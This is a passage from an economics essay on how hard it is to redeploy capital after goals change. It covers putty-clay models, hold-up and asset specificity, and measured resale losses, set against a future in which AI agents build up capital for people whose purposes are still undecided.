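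The last column doesn't depend on how fast the economy was growing before. The wait could be even longer, because the formula assumes that machines of every age are equally likely to fail. Gilchrist and Williams (1998), in *Investment, Capacity, and Output*, found this a fair approximation when machines of the same vintage differ widely in productivity, so that owners retire some early and others late. If the machines are nearly identical, owners retire them all at about the same age. After a period of yearly doubling, about 90% of the stock would be less than three years old, so if every machine lasted 20 years, very few would need replacing in the next 17.

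Stopping growth also leaves people with far more capacity to build machines than they need. In an economy that doubles yearly, the capital goods built each year amount to about 75% of the existing stock. Replacing wear takes only 6% of the stock, so more than nine tenths of this capacity would sit idle. People could avoid much of this waste by changing what they build before they end growth. A year or two of continued investment would give them a large stock suited to their new purposes, as long as the machine makers could produce it.

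### From input proportions to purposes

Like Solow's growth model, the standard putty-clay models have only one good, so capital can change purpose without loss. In these models, installation fixes the amount of labour or energy used per unit of output.

Applying the theory to later ends requires the added assumption that investors choose a product when they choose a design, and that the machine can never make anything else of value. If this is true, people with new purposes can redirect only new investment, and the formulas for the new share can be used to calculate how long they must wait. If it's false, the formulas still describe the ages of the machines but not how well they suit the new purposes.

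A plant's inputs can be fixed even when its output has many uses. A gas-fired power station needs much the same amount of gas for each unit of electricity throughout its life, but the electricity can serve many ends. The reverse is also possible, since a cement kiln may be able to burn coal, gas or waste but makes only cement. The evidence from energy use and from postwar Germany and Japan concerns inputs, so it supports the putty-clay account of delay but does not show how much capital is tied to a particular end.

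The added assumption is realistic for a bottling line or a press that stamps out one model of car door, but much less so for a warehouse, a lathe or a general-purpose computer. Even where it holds, the capital remains useful if its product does, as turbines do for anyone whose plans require electricity. The putty-clay argument is therefore strongest for machines whose specialised product the new plans do not need, directly or indirectly. Such machines are probably a minority of the capital in a modern economy, but they could be a large part of the capital that an AI system had built for one narrow purpose.

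A more moderate assumption is that machines can be switched to other products but lose some of their value. If old capital keeps 35% of its value in its new use, an economy that doubles yearly would have 69% of its capital's full value available for the new purposes after one year, compared with 53% without any conversion. With 3% growth, it would have about 74% after ten years, compared with 59%. These figures leave out the time that conversion takes.

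Demand for an old product may also fall without disappearing. Suppose its price drops by a fifth and wages stay the same. In the earlier example of machines that last 36 years, owners would immediately scrap those more than 25 years old, because wages already took more than 80% of those machines' revenue before the price fell. Younger machines would still cover their running costs. Their owners could keep using them, and employing people to work on them, for years after most people had stopped caring about the product, even though nobody would build such a machine again.

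Uncertainty about purposes also differs from the uncertainty in the models. In Gilchrist and Williams (2002), investors do not know how productive each machine will be. More uncertainty of this kind leads them to put less capital into each machine but increases total investment, because owners can idle the bad machines and employ people on the good ones. A change of purpose would make all the machines for the unwanted product bad at once, and there might not yet be enough machines for the wanted product to employ the displaced workers.

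## The transaction-cost case: assets tied to a partner, a place or a purpose

Capital with a flexible design can still be hard to redeploy. A computer that could run almost any program may stand on one customer's site, under a ten-year contract with them, and be worth much less to anyone else. Transaction-cost economists use such ties to explain why firms sign long contracts and sometimes buy their suppliers. When people want to use their wealth for something else, a partner may be able to charge them for leaving, and some ties remain even when there is no partner to bargain with.

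### From many bidders to one partner

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, began with a company that needs a part for many years and invites competitive bids from a dozen suppliers, which keeps the price down. If the work needs no special investment, the winner has to keep matching its rivals' offers. But if the winner builds special tools and its staff learn the customer's ways, the losing bidders can no longer compete on equal terms. The customer would pay more to buy from another supplier, and the supplier would earn less from its tools by serving anyone else. Williamson called this change from open competition to mutual dependence the "fundamental transformation".

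Mutual dependence makes hold-up possible, because either side can demand better terms once the other has sunk its money. In Klein and colleagues' printing-press example, the publisher could try to cut the rent, but the press owner could also threaten to remove the press. The threat could work even if it were illegal, because a newspaper publisher can't wait for a court to rule. Klein and colleagues suggested that this is why newspaper publishers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who have time to use a press in another city, generally don't.

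Unlike ordinary monopoly power, this kind of bargaining power can arise in a market that anyone may enter, because it comes from the cost of leaving a partner after the investment.

### A hold-up with numbers

Suppose a builder can put up a data centre for an AI developer for $1,000 million. After running costs, its services are worth $1,400 million to the developer over the building's life, and $400 million to the next best customer. Before construction, any price between $1,000 million and $1,400 million leaves both sides better off, and they settle on $1,150 million.

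After construction, the builder has spent the money and would accept anything above $400 million rather than lose the developer. The developer, if it has no other supplier, would pay up to $1,400 million. Suppose one of them finds a way to reopen the price and they split the difference, which Benjamin Klein notes is common in theoretical models. The new price is $900 million, and the builder loses $100 million. A builder who expects this will refuse the job, and the two will miss a joint gain of $400 million.

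The builder might instead choose a more adaptable design, which costs $50 million more but is worth $750 million to the next best customer.

| $ million | Tailored design | Adaptable design |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Value to the developer | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Value to the next best customer | 400 | 750 |
| Price if they split the difference | 900 | 1,075 |
| Builder's profit at that price | −100 | 25 |
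| Joint gain if the developer stays | 400 | 350 |

With the adaptable design, the builder makes a small profit even after a hold-up, so the project goes ahead. To avoid being locked in, firms choose less specialised equipment than would suit them best, which Klein and colleagues counted among the costs of hold-up. For two firms that are sure of their plans, the extra $50 million is wasted.

The extra cost of an adaptable design may be worth paying for people who could change their minds. Suppose the use they might switch to is the same as the next best customer's. The adaptable design saves them $350 million if they switch, so it is worth the extra cost if the chance of switching is more than one in seven. Fear of hold-up can therefore leave an economy with more flexible capital than it would have if everyone trusted their partners.

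### Kinds of specificity

Williamson distinguished several ways an asset can become tied to a relationship. The table gives an example of each from AI infrastructure, along with what would remain of the tie if one owner held both sides.

| Kind | How the tie arises | Example | Under a single owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Owners put two assets side by side to save on transport or stocks | A data centre next to the gas plant that powers it | Moving either one costs as much as before |
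| Physical | The design suits one product or customer | A chip that a developer designs around its own models | The design stays the same |
| Human | Staff learn skills that are useful mainly in one relationship | Engineers who know the faults of one computing cluster | The skills still apply mainly to that cluster |
| Dedicated | A supplier adds ordinary capacity that only one large customer would fill | Halls that a cloud company builds for a single tenant | The capacity still needs another use if the tenant's work ends |
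| Temporal | The asset is worth much less if it arrives late | Transformers that a new site needs before it can open | A late delivery still delays the opening |
| Brand name | A reputation has value only under one name | A cloud company's name for protecting customers' data | The owner can keep the name, but it may be worth little in another industry |

Standard hardware does less to prevent dedicated capacity than any other kind of asset specificity. The servers may suit thousands of customers, but if a tenant that used a tenth of a region's servers leaves, the price that the others pay will fall.

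All six definitions concern a relationship rather than a use. Peter Klein points out that a machine that makes only one kind of screw is not specific in this sense if many customers want the screw. Evidence about hold-up can therefore leave out the capital that would be hardest to repurpose.

### Fisher Body and General Motors

The most famous example of hold-up involves General Motors (GM), which agreed in 1919 to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years. This promise protected Fisher Body, which had to expand its plants mainly to serve GM. To protect GM, the contract set the price at 17.6% above Fisher Body's costs, excluding interest on capital.

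Klein and colleagues argued that the arrangement broke down when demand surged. By 1924 more than 65% of GM's cars had closed bodies. Fisher Body was producing much more per unit of capital, and GM thought the price too high. Fisher Body also refused to build its plants next to GM's assembly plants. On this account, GM found the relationship intolerable and bought the rest of the company in 1926.

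Ronald Coase, who had founded the study of transaction costs in the 1930s, rejected the story in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000). He pointed out that GM had owned 60% of Fisher Body since 1919 and that the body plants Fisher Body built between 1922 and 1925 were near GM's own. By 1924 three of the Fisher brothers sat on GM's board, and a year later one of them was running Cadillac. Coase thought it ludicrous to suppose that they had been cheating a company they helped to manage. He believed GM bought the remaining shares to draw the brothers further into its organisation and to keep anyone else from acquiring the shares.

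Coase's doubts went back to a trip to the United States in 1931–32, when businessmen told him that firms had ways to deal with specialised equipment. A customer could buy the equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant. In Milwaukee, he visited A. O. Smith, which made car frames with machinery largely specific to GM. The two companies worked together harmoniously for decades without merging.

Benjamin Klein replied in the same issue of the journal with *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm* (2000). He explained that GM's 60% stake had not given it control, because until October 1924 its shares were in a trust whose four trustees, including Fred Fisher, had to vote unanimously. He agreed that the contract had worked well up to then, and found that 12 of the 14 assembly plants Fisher Body built or bought in those years were near GM plants. He dated the hold-up to 1925–26, when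 Fisher Body would not invest in a new plant at Flint, Michigan. Coase instead attributed that dispute to Fisher Body's other customers, which it could supply more cheaply from Detroit.

In his later summary, Klein moved the start of the hold-up to 1922. Fisher Body resisted building beside GM's plants and agreed only after GM offered to provide half the new capital. The price formula did not change, so Fisher Body kept collecting a markup meant to pay for capital that GM was now partly providing. This version fits the location of the plants, but it is harder to test, because Klein now treats both Fisher Body's reluctance to build and its agreement to build as parts of a hold-up. He also acknowledged that GM had owned the most specialised tools, the dies for shaping body panels, as the businessmen had told Coase.

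Other economists have explained the merger without hold-up. *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) mentions two of their suggestions, that the merger helped the companies learn from each other and that it improved how they coordinated production and stocks. *The holdup game* (2020) says that hold-up is well defined in theory but elusive in practice. The Fisher Body case is therefore weak evidence that hold-up is common, although both sides accept that firms go to some trouble to prevent it.

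The 1926 merger let GM decide for itself where to make bodies, but GM still needed a new plant at Flint. That plant opened in November 1926, and the Detroit plant closed the following year.

### How well economists can measure specificity

The broader evidence is stronger than this one case. Many studies have found that firms are more likely to merge with a supplier when the investments each makes are more specific to the other. Benjamin Klein cites the economist Michael Whinston, who called this finding "one of the great success stories in industrial organization".

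These studies do not all measure the same thing. *The many faces of asset specificity* (2011), a review of the field, criticises researchers for measuring specificity in inconsistent and rather ad hoc ways. For example, one researcher might record the distance between two plants, while another asks managers how hard it would be to change suppliers. Both might find that mergers are more common where specificity is high, but neither would learn what share of its value a plant would keep if it were put to another use. That requires price data, such as the resale losses economists have measured.

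Englander makes a different criticism in *Technology and Oliver Williamson's economics*, which is that site and physical specificity are themselves facts about technology. Williamson maintained that firms take over their suppliers to save on contracting costs, and that technology rarely decides the matter. If Englander is right, Williamson's theory of the firm depends more on engineering than he admitted. This matters for redeployment because the part of specificity that comes from engineering stays with the asset whoever owns it, while legal changes can sometimes remove the rest.

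### Capital goods that depend on each other

The economist Ludwig Lachmann approached specificity from the side of production. He held that most capital goods have several uses but not an unlimited number, and he called this multiple specificity. The Fraser Institute's *Capital and the Structure of Production* (2023) lists it as one of three features of capital that he emphasised, along with heterogeneity (capital goods differ from one another) and complementarity (they are productive mainly in combination).

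Complementarity makes it hard to say how flexible a single asset is. A data centre combines processors, cooling equipment, a building and a large grid connection. If the owner melts scrap metal there instead, the grid connection may keep all its value, while the processors may be worth nothing on that site. The processors could still be valuable to somebody with a suitable building and spare power. But if many owners close data centres at once, more processors will be for sale and fewer buildings will be available to house them.

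In *Capital and Its Structure*, Lachmann (1956) treated the combinations of buildings, machines and stocks that firms assemble as the basic units of capital. Within the limits of technology, each combination reflects its owners' and managers' production plan and expectations. His 1977 preface warned that the effects of a bad investment can spread well beyond its owner. An owner who finds that a machine was a mistake stops replacing it, which reduces the output of the firms that make such machines. Those firms may then stop replacing their own equipment.

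This creates a difficulty for AI agents that accumulate wealth for people who have not chosen their goals. Christiano's AI could value each asset partly by how easily people could convert it. But if it valued assets one at a time, it might buy standard servers, turbines and warehouses that together are useful mainly for running more AI systems. It would have to assess what the whole collection could do after a change of plan, and which missing pieces would be slow to obtain.

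Complementary goods can also increase an old asset's value. An abandoned aluminium smelter may have little use as a smelter, but its grid connection could be very valuable to someone who has processors but needs electricity. An asset's next best use therefore depends on what others have built since, and the original owner may not be able to predict that use.

### Contracts that tie up general hardware

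A contract can make ordinary equipment specific. Klein and colleagues describe how Tastee-Freez made the owners of its soft ice cream shops buy almost all their equipment, but rented them the final part, a patented feeder, for a dollar a month. Without the feeder, the rest was worth much less. The three economists thought the company intended this, so that an owner who lowered the quality of the ice cream could lose the feeder and, with it, most of the equipment's resale value.

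Computing contracts can have a similar effect without any special parts. In September 2025 the cloud company Nebius reported to American regulators a five-year agreement to supply Microsoft with computing capacity from a new data centre in Vineland, New Jersey. The agreement was worth about $17.4 billion through 2031, or $19.4 billion if Microsoft took extra capacity. If Nebius missed the delivery date for part of the capacity and could not offer a substitute, Microsoft could cancel that part. Nebius planned to pay for the equipment partly with debt secured on the contract, which would give its lenders an interest in keeping the contract in force.

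A joint venture can spread the risk that a tenant will leave. In October 2025 Meta announced a venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to develop a data-centre campus in Louisiana for about $27 billion. The funds took 80% and Meta kept 20%. Meta would lease the campus for only four years at first, with options to extend. In return, it guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. Meta would have to make a capped payment to the venture if it left and the campus had lost too much value.

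In the worked example, a developer who left a binding contract on the first day would owe the builder $750 million, the difference between the agreed price and what the next customer would pay. That payment transfers wealth without destroying any. The economy loses only because the data centre is less valuable in its new use. The total influence of the developer's group falls by the amount of the payment if the builder works for a rival, but not if the builder belongs to the same group.

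Undecided people therefore fare worse under contracts than a rival with a fixed goal. An AI that knows it wants paperclips can get a low price for steel by signing a 20-year agreement. People who may want something else in ten years have to pay for the right to leave, sign shorter agreements on worse terms, or risk paying compensation if they leave. Christiano assumes in his symmetry argument that they can copy the rival's strategy, but if they signed the same long contract, they would give up some of their freedom to decide later.

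A contract should seldom keep an asset out of a much better use permanently. If a hospital would pay more for computing capacity than it is worth to the developer who reserved it, the developer will give it up at some price the hospital is willing to pay. But agreeing on that price can take time, especially if the parties are also negotiating over something else. According to Benjamin Klein, GM's negotiations to buy the rest of Fisher Body's shares were part of the reason Fisher kept supplying Buick bodies from Detroit in 1925–26, when supplying them from Flint would have been more efficient.

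Courts can be slower still. In the 1970s the American company Westinghouse cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Klein and colleagues reported that the lawsuits were still undecided nearly three years later, and that customers who settled had accepted much less than the contracts promised. A payment that arrives three years late is worth 86% of its original value at returns of 5% a year, and 30% at returns of 50%.

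### What common ownership changes

A group of people could avoid most hold-ups by having its AI systems own every stage of production, because a single owner has no reason to demand a higher price from itself. In the worked example, a single owner would build the data centre without worrying about a later quarrel, and could close it without compensating anyone.

Common ownership has drawbacks too. Managers of a division usually gain less from saving money than the owners of an independent supplier would, which Benjamin Klein thinks is why GM and Fisher Body did not merge fully in 1919. Klein and colleagues also acknowledged that people inside a firm can exploit one another. If only one engineer can maintain a machine, she can hold up her employer much as an outside contractor could. Both problems may be smaller if AI systems do the work and faithfully follow their owners' instructions, but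 that depends on solving the alignment problem that Christiano put first on his list.

Even a perfectly run group would still be tied down by the site, design and skills in the table of specific assets, and it might have more of these ties than separate firms would. A single owner does not fear hold-up, so it would choose the tailored data centre, which yields a joint gain of $400 million instead of $350 million. It would pay for the adaptable one only if it considered that its own purposes might change. Many separate firms that distrust each other would get some of this flexibility by accident.

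### AI agents and cheaper contracts

Firms might use AI agents to write better contracts instead of merging. Peyman Shahidi, Gili Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that AI agents could greatly reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, although they could also congest markets and make prices harder to compare. They focus mainly on agents that act for consumers in digital markets. Buying a holiday is much simpler than building a power station for one customer, so their argument is only suggestive for large specific investments.

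In Williamson's theory, the agents would need either perfect foresight or honest partners to avoid serious contracting problems. He held that these problems arise only when people cannot foresee and describe everything that may happen and some of them are also willing to mislead others for gain. Perfect foresight would allow a contract to cover every event, while honest partners would need only a general clause promising to disclose what they knew and to cooperate when something unexpected happened.

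AI agents might weaken either condition. They could draft terms for thousands of possible events, watch for breaches and renegotiate within hours. But they could also be better than people at finding and exploiting gaps in an agreement. People's future goals are especially hard to describe in advance, but a contract can instead set a price for leaving at any time and for any reason, as Meta's guarantee partly does.

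Cheaper contracts would probably reduce the time and money people lose in disputes when they change plans. They would not make site-bound or specialised assets easier to convert. They could encourage firms to build more of them, because a builder who trusts the contract can safely choose a tailored design, just as a single owner can.

Firms also rely on the prospect of future business to deter their partners from cheating. In Klein and colleagues' model, the buyer pays a premium over running costs that is large enough that the supplier would lose more by being dismissed than it could gain by cheating. Suppose a supplier could gain 100 by cheating and earns a premium of 10 a year. At an interest rate of 5%, a premium that continues forever is worth 200 today, so the supplier doesn't cheat. If both sides know the trade will end in five years, the remaining premiums are worth only 43, so the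 supplier gains more by cheating.

In a fast growth phase, interest rates may be very high, which makes future premiums less valuable. At a rate of 50%, a constant premium of 10 a year is worth only 20. But if the trade grows by 45% a year, a premium that starts at 10 and grows with it is again worth 200. Suppliers would have good reason to behave well while they expected growth to continue, but much less reason once they learned that people were about to choose their goals and stop ordering machines. A third party such as an escrow agent could help by holding part of each supplier's payment until the change was complete.

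## How much value survives when capital changes use

Several calculations so far have assumed that 35% of capital's value survives a change of use. That figure is an average across American industries, and it comes from appraisers' estimates of what bankrupt companies' buildings and equipment would sell for. Evidence from actual sales is scarcer because researchers need both a machine's original price and its resale price, and firms seldom publish either.

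### Three aerospace plants

In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) obtained such prices from aerospace companies by agreeing not to name them. American defence purchases of aerospace equipment more than tripled in real terms between 1977 and 1988, then fell back to their 1977 level by 1995. Three companies, each giving up a large plant in southern California, shared their sales records. They had sold more than 20,000 lots, with items ranging from milling machines to cafeteria chairs, to about 1,200 buyers for a total of $18.7 million.

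For 129 of the more valuable lots, all from one plant, the company also disclosed when it had bought the equipment and for how much. Ramey and Shapiro converted these costs to current prices and subtracted depreciation, which they estimated at an average of 4.9% a year. They set aside two very large structures that had to come apart before anyone could move them. For the other 127 lots, they estimated how far the sale price fell short of depreciated replacement cost:

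sale price = constant + (1 − discount) × depreciated replacement cost

The constant is small, and another term accounts for machines the company had rebuilt. On average, the equipment sold for 28% of its depreciated replacement cost.

| Equipment | Lots | Discount | Resale price of a new $100,000 item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklifts and loaders | 6 | 42% | $59,000 |
| Machine tools | 99 | 63% | $38,000 |
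| Measuring instruments | 7 | 63% | $38,000 |
| Miscellaneous | 8 | 69% | $32,000 |
| Profilers | 7 | 84% | $17,000 |

Profilers lost the most value and forklifts the least, though there were only a few lots of each. Profilers are at least 75 feet long, can move large parts of a wing or fuselage into position for cutting, and have little use outside aerospace. The 99 machine tools are a reasonable sample, and they recovered less than 40% of their cost even though machine tools have one of the busiest second-hand markets of any equipment. The two structures lost about 96%.

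Other aerospace firms bought 24% of the equipment by value, about 30 times their share of American spending on new equipment. Metalworking and machinery firms bought 28%, and dealers bought another 23%, some of which they probably resold to aerospace firms. More than a third of the equipment left California. Aerospace firms paid about 40% more than outsiders for comparable equipment, and nearly twice as much for the newest machine tools. They paid more even though their own industry was in a slump, so the machines must have suited outsiders' work much less well.

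The machines sold fairly quickly, but many had been underused for years beforehand. The first plant's owner cut production and employment by about 75% over four years before deciding to close it. Sales began 13 months after that decision and took four months of private negotiation and a week of auctions. Auctions at the second plant ran for a year and a half. In an earlier slump, one of the plants had run at very low output for almost a decade without selling any equipment. Ramey and Shapiro think that may have been sensible, since an owner who expects to lose most of a machine's value by selling it has good reason to wait for demand to return. People unsure whether they had really changed their minds would have the same reason to leave machines idle.

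### The features that lose their value

The price of a used machine can fall a long way even if the machine works perfectly. Ramey and Shapiro describe a wind tunnel that could produce winds of 10 to 270 miles an hour. A company outside the aerospace industry bought it and rented it out for $900 an hour to customers such as designers of bicycle helmets and architects studying how air flows between buildings. Most of these customers needed only low speeds, so the ability to reach 270 miles an hour, which mattered in aerospace, was worth nothing to them.

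The machine tools had a similar problem. Aerospace firms cut much larger pieces of metal than most manufacturers do, so they need bigger and more powerful machines, and they will pay for precision that others don't require. One machine that could measure parts to within 0.0001 of an inch sold to a dealer at a large discount. Ramey and Shapiro also cite the economics department at the University of California, Riverside, which occupied a converted motel where every office had its own shower and the staff had a swimming pool.

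An asset in a new use is thus worth roughly as much as the features its new users want. What users want can change, sometimes raising the asset's value. A few of the machines in the aerospace sale were nearly 50 years old and still sold for a large part of their original cost. Only aircraft makers had used these machines at first, but other manufacturers had since adopted them, and nobody still made them.

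AI systems competing to grow quickly would probably build a lot of equipment that is extremely fast, large or precise. If people later used it for purposes that did not require such speed, size or precision, much of what the AI systems had spent on those features would be lost, even if every machine had a new user.

### Estimates from bankrupt companies

Kermani and Ma's *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* covers many more industries by using appraisals instead of sales. A company that reorganises under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law stays in business, but it has to report what its assets would fetch if it closed and sold them over six months to a year. Specialists who also run such sales usually make the estimates. Kermani and Ma collected them for about 400 public companies that filed between 2000 and 2018. Lyondell Chemical, for example, expected its plants, property and equipment,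 which had a book value of $9.4 billion, to sell for $1.6 billion, or 17% of book value.

The recovery rate for fixed assets averaged 35% across nearly 50 industries, ranging from 4% for car dealers to 62% for transportation services. Clothes shops recovered only 8%, largely because they rent their premises and mostly own fittings for one particular space.

The industry figures are less certain than the overall average. Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026), in *Intangible Asset Specificity*, re-examined the same filings and found that at most half of the industry averages were based on five or more companies. They also note that companies often write down their assets as they approach bankruptcy. This lowers the book value and so raises the recovery rate, which reached 123% for one oil and gas producer. The average may therefore be below 35% when measured against what owners originally spent, less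 depreciation.

The filings could also understate liquidation values, because a company that wants to reorganise has a motive to make liquidation look unattractive. Kermani and Ma think this motive is weak, since the typical company in their sample was worth twice as much in operation as in liquidation and had no need to exaggerate. Their figures also agree fairly well with real sales. The filings imply a recovery rate of 32% for aerospace equipment, compared with 28% in the California sales, and about 60% for construction equipment, compared with 55% in a large set of auctions.

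Firms also seem to take these losses into account when they invest. Kermani and Ma used share-price volatility as a measure of uncertainty and found that when a company's volatility rose, it cut investment more if its industry's fixed assets had low recovery rates. They estimated that the effect would disappear at a recovery rate of 100%.

Some economists have inferred much smaller losses from models of how firms invest. Kermani and Ma cite estimates of 43% by Nicholas Bloom and about 7% by Andrea Lanteri. Firms that can choose what to sell may avoid selling their most specialised assets. In industries where the recovery rate was 10 percentage points higher, firms were 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to sell some fixed assets in a given year. Ordinary second-hand sales therefore understate the losses people would face if they had to convert everything.

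### Mobility, customization and durability

Kermani and Ma looked for physical causes of low recovery and measured three in each industry. They measured mobility by the cost of transporting equipment from maker to user, relative to the cost of producing it. They measured customization by the share of production costs spent on design, since an asset made for one customer usually needs more design work. For durability, they used the depreciation rate, because an asset that wears out quickly loses value while its owner looks for a buyer.

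Recovery rates were lower in industries whose assets were harder to move, more customized or less durable. Measures of these traits, adjusted for equipment's share of an industry's capital, explained 38% of the variation between industries. Customization mattered most. Removing all design costs would raise the average recovery rate by an estimated 58 percentage points, compared with 12 for removing transport costs and 11 for removing depreciation.

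If all three were zero, the equation would predict a recovery rate of 129%, though the margin of error includes 100%. Kermani and Ma conclude that these physical obstacles can account for the whole gap between what assets cost and what they would sell for. That is plausible, but no industry has design costs near zero, so the prediction goes well beyond the data. Design spending is also an indirect measure of customization. It includes some advertising and management consulting, although a narrower definition gave similar results.

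Customization is also the easiest of the three for a builder to change. A turbine will always be heavy, but its buyer can often choose a standard model over one designed for a single site. At least one car maker has paid extra for machine tools it could easily reconfigure. If AI systems made design work very cheap, firms might tailor far more of their equipment to a single job, but the same systems could also make it cheaper to redesign that equipment later.

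### Software and other intangibles

Companies also own intangible assets such as software, patents, licences, brands and customer data. Kermani and Ma put the average recovery rate for these at 25%, or 32% without goodwill, the amount a company paid for another business beyond the book value of its assets. On these figures, intangibles are not much harder to sell than factories. Between 1990 and 2016, intangibles grew from 6% to 26% of American public companies' book assets, while the estimated liquidation value of those assets stayed about the same.

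Payne-Mann and Sloan argue that this result comes from a mismatch in the accounts. A company records a patent it buys as an asset, but it generally treats the research behind its own inventions as an expense. An appraiser counts what both kinds of invention would sell for. Kermani and Ma therefore divided the sale value of all a company's intangibles by the cost of only the purchased ones.

The parent company of American Airlines had routes, airport slots and gates with a book value of $869 million and an estimated sale value of $3.66 billion, a recovery rate of 421%. The rate fell to 89% when Payne-Mann and Sloan added $289 million from other intangibles to the sale value and an estimated $3.56 billion of past spending on internally built intangibles to the book value. Frontier Airlines expected to recover $19.7 million from intangibles with no book value, so it had no recovery rate and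 Kermani and Ma left it out. With internal spending included, its rate was 10%. Payne-Mann and Sloan also included internal spending for 327 bankruptcies and found an average rate across industries of less than 3%.

They had to estimate the internal spending with a rough rule, which counts all research and development and 30% of selling and administrative costs, and writes both off over time. They also entered a recovery of zero for 161 companies that listed no intangibles in their filings, though some may have had minor intangibles that the appraisers did not list.

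Even so, their criticism of the 25% average is convincing. Most companies in the original data had recovery rates for intangibles between 0% and 10%, and a few outliers, one as high as 799%, raised the average. But the figure of less than 3% does not measure conversion loss either, because it compares sale values with everything companies spent, including failed research and long-forgotten advertising. Much of that spending had lost its value before the companies tried to sell their assets.

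Neither pair of researchers gives a separate rate for software, and a resale price would be a poor guide to how well software can serve a new purpose. Kermani and Ma note that people can use an intangible asset in many places at once. A hospital can run a copy of a factory's scheduling program without taking it away from the factory. The program might sell for very little, perhaps because rivals have their own versions, and still be just as useful after people change their goals. But code that controls one specialised production line is worth nothing once the line closes.

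### The industries closest to AI infrastructure

Four of the industries in the bankruptcy data overlap with the businesses that make, power, connect and run computers.

| Industry | What it includes | Fixed assets | Inventory | Intangibles (Kermani and Ma) | Intangibles (Payne-Mann and Sloan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic equipment | Chips, but also household appliances | 35% | 32% | 38% | Under 10% |
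| Electric and gas | Power stations and grids | 50% | 35% | 44% | 37% |
| Communications | Telephone, cable and broadcasting | 24% | 29% | 20% | Under 10% |
| Business services | Software and data processing, but also advertising | 31% | 44% | 6% | Under 10% |

Payne-Mann and Sloan think their figure for utilities is too high, because their data source records most of the relevant spending under a heading their rule doesn't cover.

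Utilities have the highest recovery rate of the four for fixed assets, but half the cost is still lost. The buyer of a power station is likely to be another electricity company, so people who still wanted electricity could avoid much of this loss by keeping the station running. The recovery rate for communications is less than half that of utilities, but people could also avoid much of the loss there if their new plans used the same networks.

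These averages are only a rough guide to how much value AI infrastructure would retain, because the filings end in 2018, when few companies owned anything like a present-day AI data centre.

### Why a sale price can exaggerate the loss

The firm that could make the best use of a machine may never hear that it is for sale. The owner of the first aerospace plant spent four months looking for private buyers. Other aerospace firms bought two thirds of the equipment sold this way, by value, but only 10% of what the three plants sold at auction. Equipment sold privately also fetched about 55% more than comparable equipment at auction, partly because more of the buyers were from the industry.

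Sellers who need money quickly can't wait for such a search. The first plant's owner had plenty of cash, but the second's was deep in debt and went straight to auction. Less than 5% of the equipment sold there went to aerospace firms, although the two plants appear to have had similar machines. Ramey and Shapiro cite a similar finding by Todd Pulvino, that airlines short of money got lower prices for used aircraft. AI agents that could check every possible buyer within hours would probably reduce this part of the loss, since it comes from poor matching rather than from the machines themselves.

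Buyers may also offer less because they can't tell good machines from bad ones. If owners usually keep their best equipment, buyers will suspect that anything for sale has a hidden fault. Ramey and Shapiro doubt that this explains the discounts they found. The plants closed because of defence cuts and sold all their equipment, good and bad. Industry sources told them that aerospace companies maintained their equipment well and that the technology had changed little.

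At their request, Pulvino ran a similar calculation for 391 aircraft that airlines had sold between 1978 and 1991. The discount was about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero, so a second-hand sale need not involve a large loss. But the aircraft stayed in the same use and the airline industry was growing, whereas most of the aerospace machinery left a shrinking industry. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of changing use from that of the slump.

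### If everyone converts at once

The companies in these studies had buyers for their capital who would disappear if most people changed their purposes at the same time. Even at the bottom of the aerospace slump, some firms were still building aircraft and many others were cutting metal.

Ramey and Shapiro estimate that machine tools recovered about 40% of their replacement cost when sold to aerospace firms and about 28% when sold to buyers outside the industry. Without aerospace buyers, the average would therefore have been about 28%, and lower still if metalworking firms had also stopped buying. Other industries could recover much less. One auction expert rated aerospace 10 out of 10 for how easily it could sell its equipment to other sectors, and rated steel 2.

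Kermani and Ma found a milder effect. When an industry's sales growth was 10 percentage points lower, its recovery rate for fixed assets was only about 1.5 points lower. At that rate, a 50-point drop in growth would reduce recovery by 7.5 points. But this estimate comes mostly from ordinary good and bad years in single industries, when firms elsewhere were still buying, so it is weak evidence about a change that affects most industries together.

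Some old equipment might even become more valuable. If everyone suddenly wanted hospitals, the makers of hospital equipment would have long waiting lists, and a used lathe ready for the work now might be worth more than a new one due in two years. Forklifts, cranes and ordinary machine tools would probably hold their value, while profilers might sell for scrap. The average recovery rate could move either way, but the gap between general and specialised equipment would almost certainly widen.

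### The seller's loss and society's loss

Part of a seller's loss is usually the buyer's gain. Suppose a lathe with a depreciated replacement cost of 100 sells at auction for 38, so the seller loses 62. The buyer pays the auctioneer another 4 and spends 6 on moving and installing the lathe, which brings her total cost to 48. It is worth 60 in her workshop, so she gains 12. If the auctioneer's fee just covers the cost of holding the auction, society loses the difference of 50.

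The buyer's gain is smaller when more people bid, because the winner must pay nearly as much as the lathe is worth to her. The auctioneers told Ramey and Shapiro that most of the larger items had several bidders, so the seller's loss in those auctions may be close to society's. The gap could be larger in private sales.

Occasionally, we can learn almost nothing from the resale price about how much value survives. Ramey and Shapiro mention a profiler, a metal-cutting machine, that cost $5 million new and sold at auction for $2,500. The seller lost almost everything regardless of what the buyer did with it. Society also lost nearly all of the machine's value if the buyer melted it down, but may have lost much less if the buyer used it to cut metal.

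A group whose AI systems owned all the capital would be both seller and buyer, so only society's loss would matter to it. The average of 28 cents leaves out some of that loss. It does not count the years when the machines stood half idle, or the buildings, none of which the aerospace companies had managed to sell. Owners often demolish old plants because removing asbestos and meeting other environmental standards would cost more than the buildings would sell for. The sample also covered only lots that sold for at least $10,000, so it would have missed a sale like that of the $2,500 profiler.

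The workers from these plants adapted far better than the machines. Ramey and Shapiro cite a study of Californian aerospace workers in the same period. It found that those who left their firms but stayed in steady work in the state earned on average 4% to 5% less than before. If AI systems did most of the work in an economy, and could learn new jobs at least as easily as people do, much of that economy's productive capacity might move to new uses with little loss of value. The computers they ran on would still need to suit the new work.

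### Breaking up a business or keeping it whole

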